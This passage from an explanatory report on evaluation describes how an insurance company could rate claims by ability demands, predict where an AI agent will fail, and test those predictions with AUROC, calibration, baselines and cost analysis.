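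Raters should see everything the agent will see. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate coding tasks on features such as how much specialist knowledge they require, and used the ratings to predict which tasks agents would solve. On one benchmark, predictions based only on the problem description had an AUROC of 0.79. When the rater also saw the existing code, the tests and the correct solution, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The gains on three other benchmarks ranged from 0.01 to 0.06.

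New insurance claims don't come with a correct answer. If the company wants to use ratings to decide which claims go to a person, it therefore needs to test ratings that the models made without seeing the answer.

Putka and colleagues propose repeated runs on several models for O\*NET's AI indices. A company can use the same method to separate two kinds of error. If one model rates the same claim 2 on one run and 4 on the next, averaging more runs will help. If one model always gives 2 and another always gives 4, the company should look for an ambiguity in the rubric, because more runs won't resolve the disagreement.

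When raters disagree about a scale, the company should rewrite its anchors and have the raters use them on new claims. "Problem sensitivity" might become two scales, one for noticing that documents conflict and one for noticing that something is missing. If the disagreement persists, the company should drop the scale, because the meaning of a high rating is unclear. Prunty and colleagues dropped a scale when the rank correlation and weighted kappa between models were both below 0.30.

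Raters should record working conditions separately from abilities, because the two need different remedies. Working conditions include missing documents, conflicting versions of the policy and whether the agent can contact the customer. Raters could identify other conditions by using the critical incident technique to collect accounts of past failures.

### Measuring the agent on the same scales

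The agent's levels must come from items that were scored with the same rubrics as the task. A level of 4.6 on ADeLe's scale for verbal comprehension can't be compared with a demand of 3.33 on the company's own scale, because the scales have different anchors.

The 200 set-up claims can supply some of these items, but few will be very demanding, and many will be demanding in several ways at once. The company can fill the gaps with invented claims. To measure problem sensitivity, for instance, it could write short claims under a simple policy and plant one inconsistency in each, ranging from obvious to so subtle that only an experienced handler would notice it. The agent's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

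### A prediction for one claim

Suppose these measurements put the agent at 4.6 for written comprehension, 4.2 for deductive reasoning and 3.4 for problem sensitivity. The table compares those levels with the three raters' mean ratings of the claims task.

| Ability | Agent's level | Mean demand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 4.6 | 3.33 | +1.27 |
| Deductive reasoning | 4.2 | 3.67 | +0.53 |
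| Problem sensitivity | 3.4 | 3.67 | −0.27 |

The same logistic curve as before, with a slope of 1, turns these margins into probabilities. The compensatory rule uses the average margin, 0.51, which gives a predicted chance of success of about 62%. The weakest-link rule uses only the lowest margin, −0.27, which gives about 43%, so it predicts failure where the compensatory rule predicts success.

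The demand ratings for problem sensitivity were 2, 4 and 5, a spread that the mean doesn't show. The next table shows the predictions for each rating, with the other two demands left at their means.

| Problem sensitivity rating | Margin | Average of the margins | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Rater A) | +1.4 | 74% | 63% |
| 3.67 (mean) | −0.27 | 62% | 43% |
| 4 (Rater B) | −0.6 | 60% | 35% |
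| 5 (Rater C) | −1.6 | 52% | 17% |

With Rater A's rating, deductive reasoning replaces problem sensitivity as the weakest link. Its margin is 0.53, so an even lower rating for problem sensitivity wouldn't change the weakest-link prediction.

The choice of rater changes the prediction by 46 percentage points under the weakest-link rule, while the choice of rule changes it by 19 points at the mean rating, so the company should resolve the raters' disagreement before deciding which rule to use. If Rater A was thinking of routine claims and Rater C of suspicious ones, the right predictions may be 63% for routine claims and 17% for suspicious ones, rather than 43% for both.

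The choice of rule matters most for suspicious claims, where the predictions are 52% and 17%, so these claims are also the best ones for testing which rule is right. Suppose the company takes claims with a problem sensitivity demand of 5 and rewrites the documents in plainer language, which lowers the written comprehension demand from 4 to 1. The compensatory rule predicts that success will rise from 46% to 70%. The weakest-link rule predicts that it will stay at 17%, because easier reading doesn't help an agent that misses the false date. A few dozen claims of each kind would be enough to distinguish these predictions.

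The slope is also an assumption. With a slope of 1, the agent needs a margin of about 2.9 to reach a 95% chance of success. If it handles 95% of some kinds of claim correctly with smaller margins, the true curve is steeper. With a slope of 2, the weakest-link prediction for Rater C's rating falls from 17% to 4%. The company should use the set-up claims to estimate both the slope and a constant that corrects predictions that are too high or too low overall.

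Errors in measuring the agent also affect the prediction. If its true level of problem sensitivity could be anywhere from 3.0 to 3.8, the weakest-link prediction at the mean demand ranges from 34% to 53%.

### Recording the predictions first

Once the company has chosen its scales, rule and slope, it should write down a probability for each of the 400 test claims and then make no more changes. Putka and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers state in advance how they expect the O\*NET indices to relate to each other and to earlier measures, so that nobody can invent an explanation for whatever pattern appears.

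They would also check that indices of different outcomes don't correlate strongly just because they use the same method. This check is similar to the earlier test of whether raters can tell two scales apart.

The agent then processes all 400 claims, including those it will probably get wrong, so that the test covers predicted failures as well as predicted successes. Viteles had to ask his railway company to hire some low scorers for the same reason. Including likely failures is easy here because the claims are already settled, so the agent's mistakes don't reach customers. The people who grade the agent's decisions shouldn't see the predictions.

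The company could also leave one kind of claim, such as travel insurance, out of the set-up and include it only in the test, to check whether the method works on unfamiliar tasks.

### How many claims to grade

If the agent gets 80 of 100 claims right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08

so its true success rate could easily be 72% or 88%. With 400 claims, the margin of error falls to about four points.

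Running the agent several times on each claim is a poor substitute for more claims. Milletarì and Kundu separate the uncertainty in a success rate into two parts:

variance = (differences between tasks + chance variation within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose the two kinds of variation are equally large, with a variance of 0.08 each. Running 100 claims eight times each instead of once reduces the margin of error from eight percentage points to about six, while spending the same 800 runs on different claims reduces it to about three. Repeated runs are still useful on a small subset of claims, because they show how much of the agent's failure is due to chance, which no rating could predict.

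Testing the predictor takes more data than measuring the success rate does. With 80 successes and 20 failures, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so the company couldn't distinguish a mediocre predictor from a very good one. With 400 successes and 100 failures, the margin is about 0.05. Calibration is even harder to test. If the company sorts 100 claims into five groups of 20 by predicted risk, the success rate in each group has a margin of error of around 18 points.

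### What AUROC can hide

An AUROC calculated across several agents can be high even when the predictor can't tell which tasks are harder. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The main results of Ge and colleagues also combine agents. Their predictors scored 0.76 to 0.84 on new coding tasks, but a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.66 to 0.73. A company that tests two agents should calculate a separate AUROC for each.

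Repeated runs raise a similar problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tried two coding tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only those two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every run of that task the same score.

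Demand ratings can help decide which claims to send to a person before the agent starts, but they can't show that a particular run is going wrong either. Monitors that watch the agent at work might do that, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early in a run they scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

### Cheaper forecasts to beat

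The ratings are worth the effort only if they predict failure better than simpler methods do. The company can test simpler methods on the same 400 claims.

| Cheaper forecast | How to get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | Count successes on the set-up claims | Gives every claim the same chance |
| Success rate for each kind of claim | Count successes separately | Can't rank claims of the same kind |
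| Length | Count pages, or time a handler | Misses claims that are short but tricky |
| One difficulty rating | Ask a language model for a number from 1 to 5 | Doesn't show why a claim is hard |
| Handler's forecast | Ask for the chance that the agent will succeed | The handler may not know what the agent can do |
| Agent's own forecast | Ask the agent before it starts | The agent may not foresee what it will overlook |

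A general capability index isn't in the table because an agent has the same index score on every claim. The table has the single difficulty rating instead.

The length of a task's description may be an easy baseline to beat. Krsteski and Meyer found that it had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the task's difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark. Their best predictor, which combined many features of the text, reached only 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unfamiliar ones. Ranking tasks within one kind of work therefore seems much harder than an AUROC across many kinds implies.

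The agent's own forecast could be a stronger baseline. Zhou and colleagues argue against relying on a model's own uncertainty because measuring it usually requires running the model or accessing its internals, and because earlier research found it no better than outside predictors. But asking a current agent how likely it is to succeed takes almost no effort, so the company should test how well the agent's answers predict success.

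To compare calibration fairly, the company should use the set-up claims to convert page counts and difficulty ratings into probabilities. It should then calculate the difference in AUROC between the demand ratings and each alternative predictor, and repeat this on many random resamples of the test claims. If the demand ratings have the higher AUROC in nearly all the resamples, their advantage probably isn't luck.

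The largest prediction errors are worth checking, whichever forecast is more accurate. Krsteski and Meyer found that tasks that were much harder than predicted sometimes turned out to be impossible or wrongly graded, and that unexpectedly easy ones could be tasks the agents already knew. At the insurance company, the handler who settled the claim may have made the mistake.

### What the test costs

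If a handler takes ten minutes to read and rate a claim, three handlers who each rate the same 60 claims need 30 hours in total. Grading the agent's work on all 600 claims takes another 100 hours at the same pace. Grading takes most of the time, but any test of the agent would require it.

Rating tasks saves more when the agent is expensive to run. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that running 100 tasks ten times each would take about 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 4 million for predicting their difficulty. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, at $350 to $500.

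The benefit depends on how the company uses the predictions. In the earlier example, a wrong decision costs $500 and a check that always finds the error costs $50. If 20% of decisions fail and the company can't tell which claims are riskier, it should check all 400 claims, at a cost of $20,000. If the ratings identify 100 claims with only a 5% risk of failure, leaving those unchecked saves $5,000 and lets through about five errors, which cost $2,500 in total, so the company gains $2,500. If the ratings can't identify any group with a risk below 10%, skipping checks won't save money, however high the ratings' AUROC.

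### When the model changes

A new model doesn't change what a claim demands, so the company can keep its ratings and remeasure only the agent. Ge and colleagues shortened that work by treating an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its model and one for its scaffolding. This let them estimate the ability of a new combination if they had already seen both parts separately. Before the new agent attempted any tasks, this estimate was about as accurate as one based on ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting with the estimate no longer helped.

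They also chose each task so that the agent had close to a 50% chance of solving it, since a task the agent is almost certain to solve or fail provides little information. The insurance company could choose its claims this way, but it would need more than 40 because it is estimating three levels rather than one. It should also check whether the old slope and rule still fit. Ge and colleagues caution that the simple sum may stop working as developers train models together with their own scaffolding.

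If the company replaces the model that rates the claims, it should check that the new model does at least as well as the old one did in its original evaluation, as Putka and colleagues recommend. The company should avoid replacing the rating model and the agent at the same time, because if the predictions got worse, it wouldn't know which change was responsible.

### When to run a pilot instead

In a direct pilot, the agent works on incoming claims and a person checks every decision before it goes out. This is the better use of effort when a company has one common kind of task and can grade the results quickly. The company could measure the agent's success rate from a few hundred checked claims, without scales or a prediction rule. It could also see which kinds of claim the agent gets wrong and send those to people.

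Ratings are more useful when there are many kinds of task. Piloting 20 kinds with 100 cases each would take about 333 hours of grading at ten minutes a case. Ratings could help the company choose the five most promising kinds to pilot, which would reduce the grading to about 83 hours. They are also more useful when each kind of task is rare, when runs are expensive, or when it takes months to find out whether a decision was right.

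Prunty and colleagues compare their scores to an aptitude assessment, which can shortlist job candidates but doesn't remove the need for a probationary period. The company could combine the two by rating claims during the pilot and recording its predictions before anyone checks the agent's work. If a single difficulty rating predicts the failures as well as the longer list of abilities does, the company can stop using the list.
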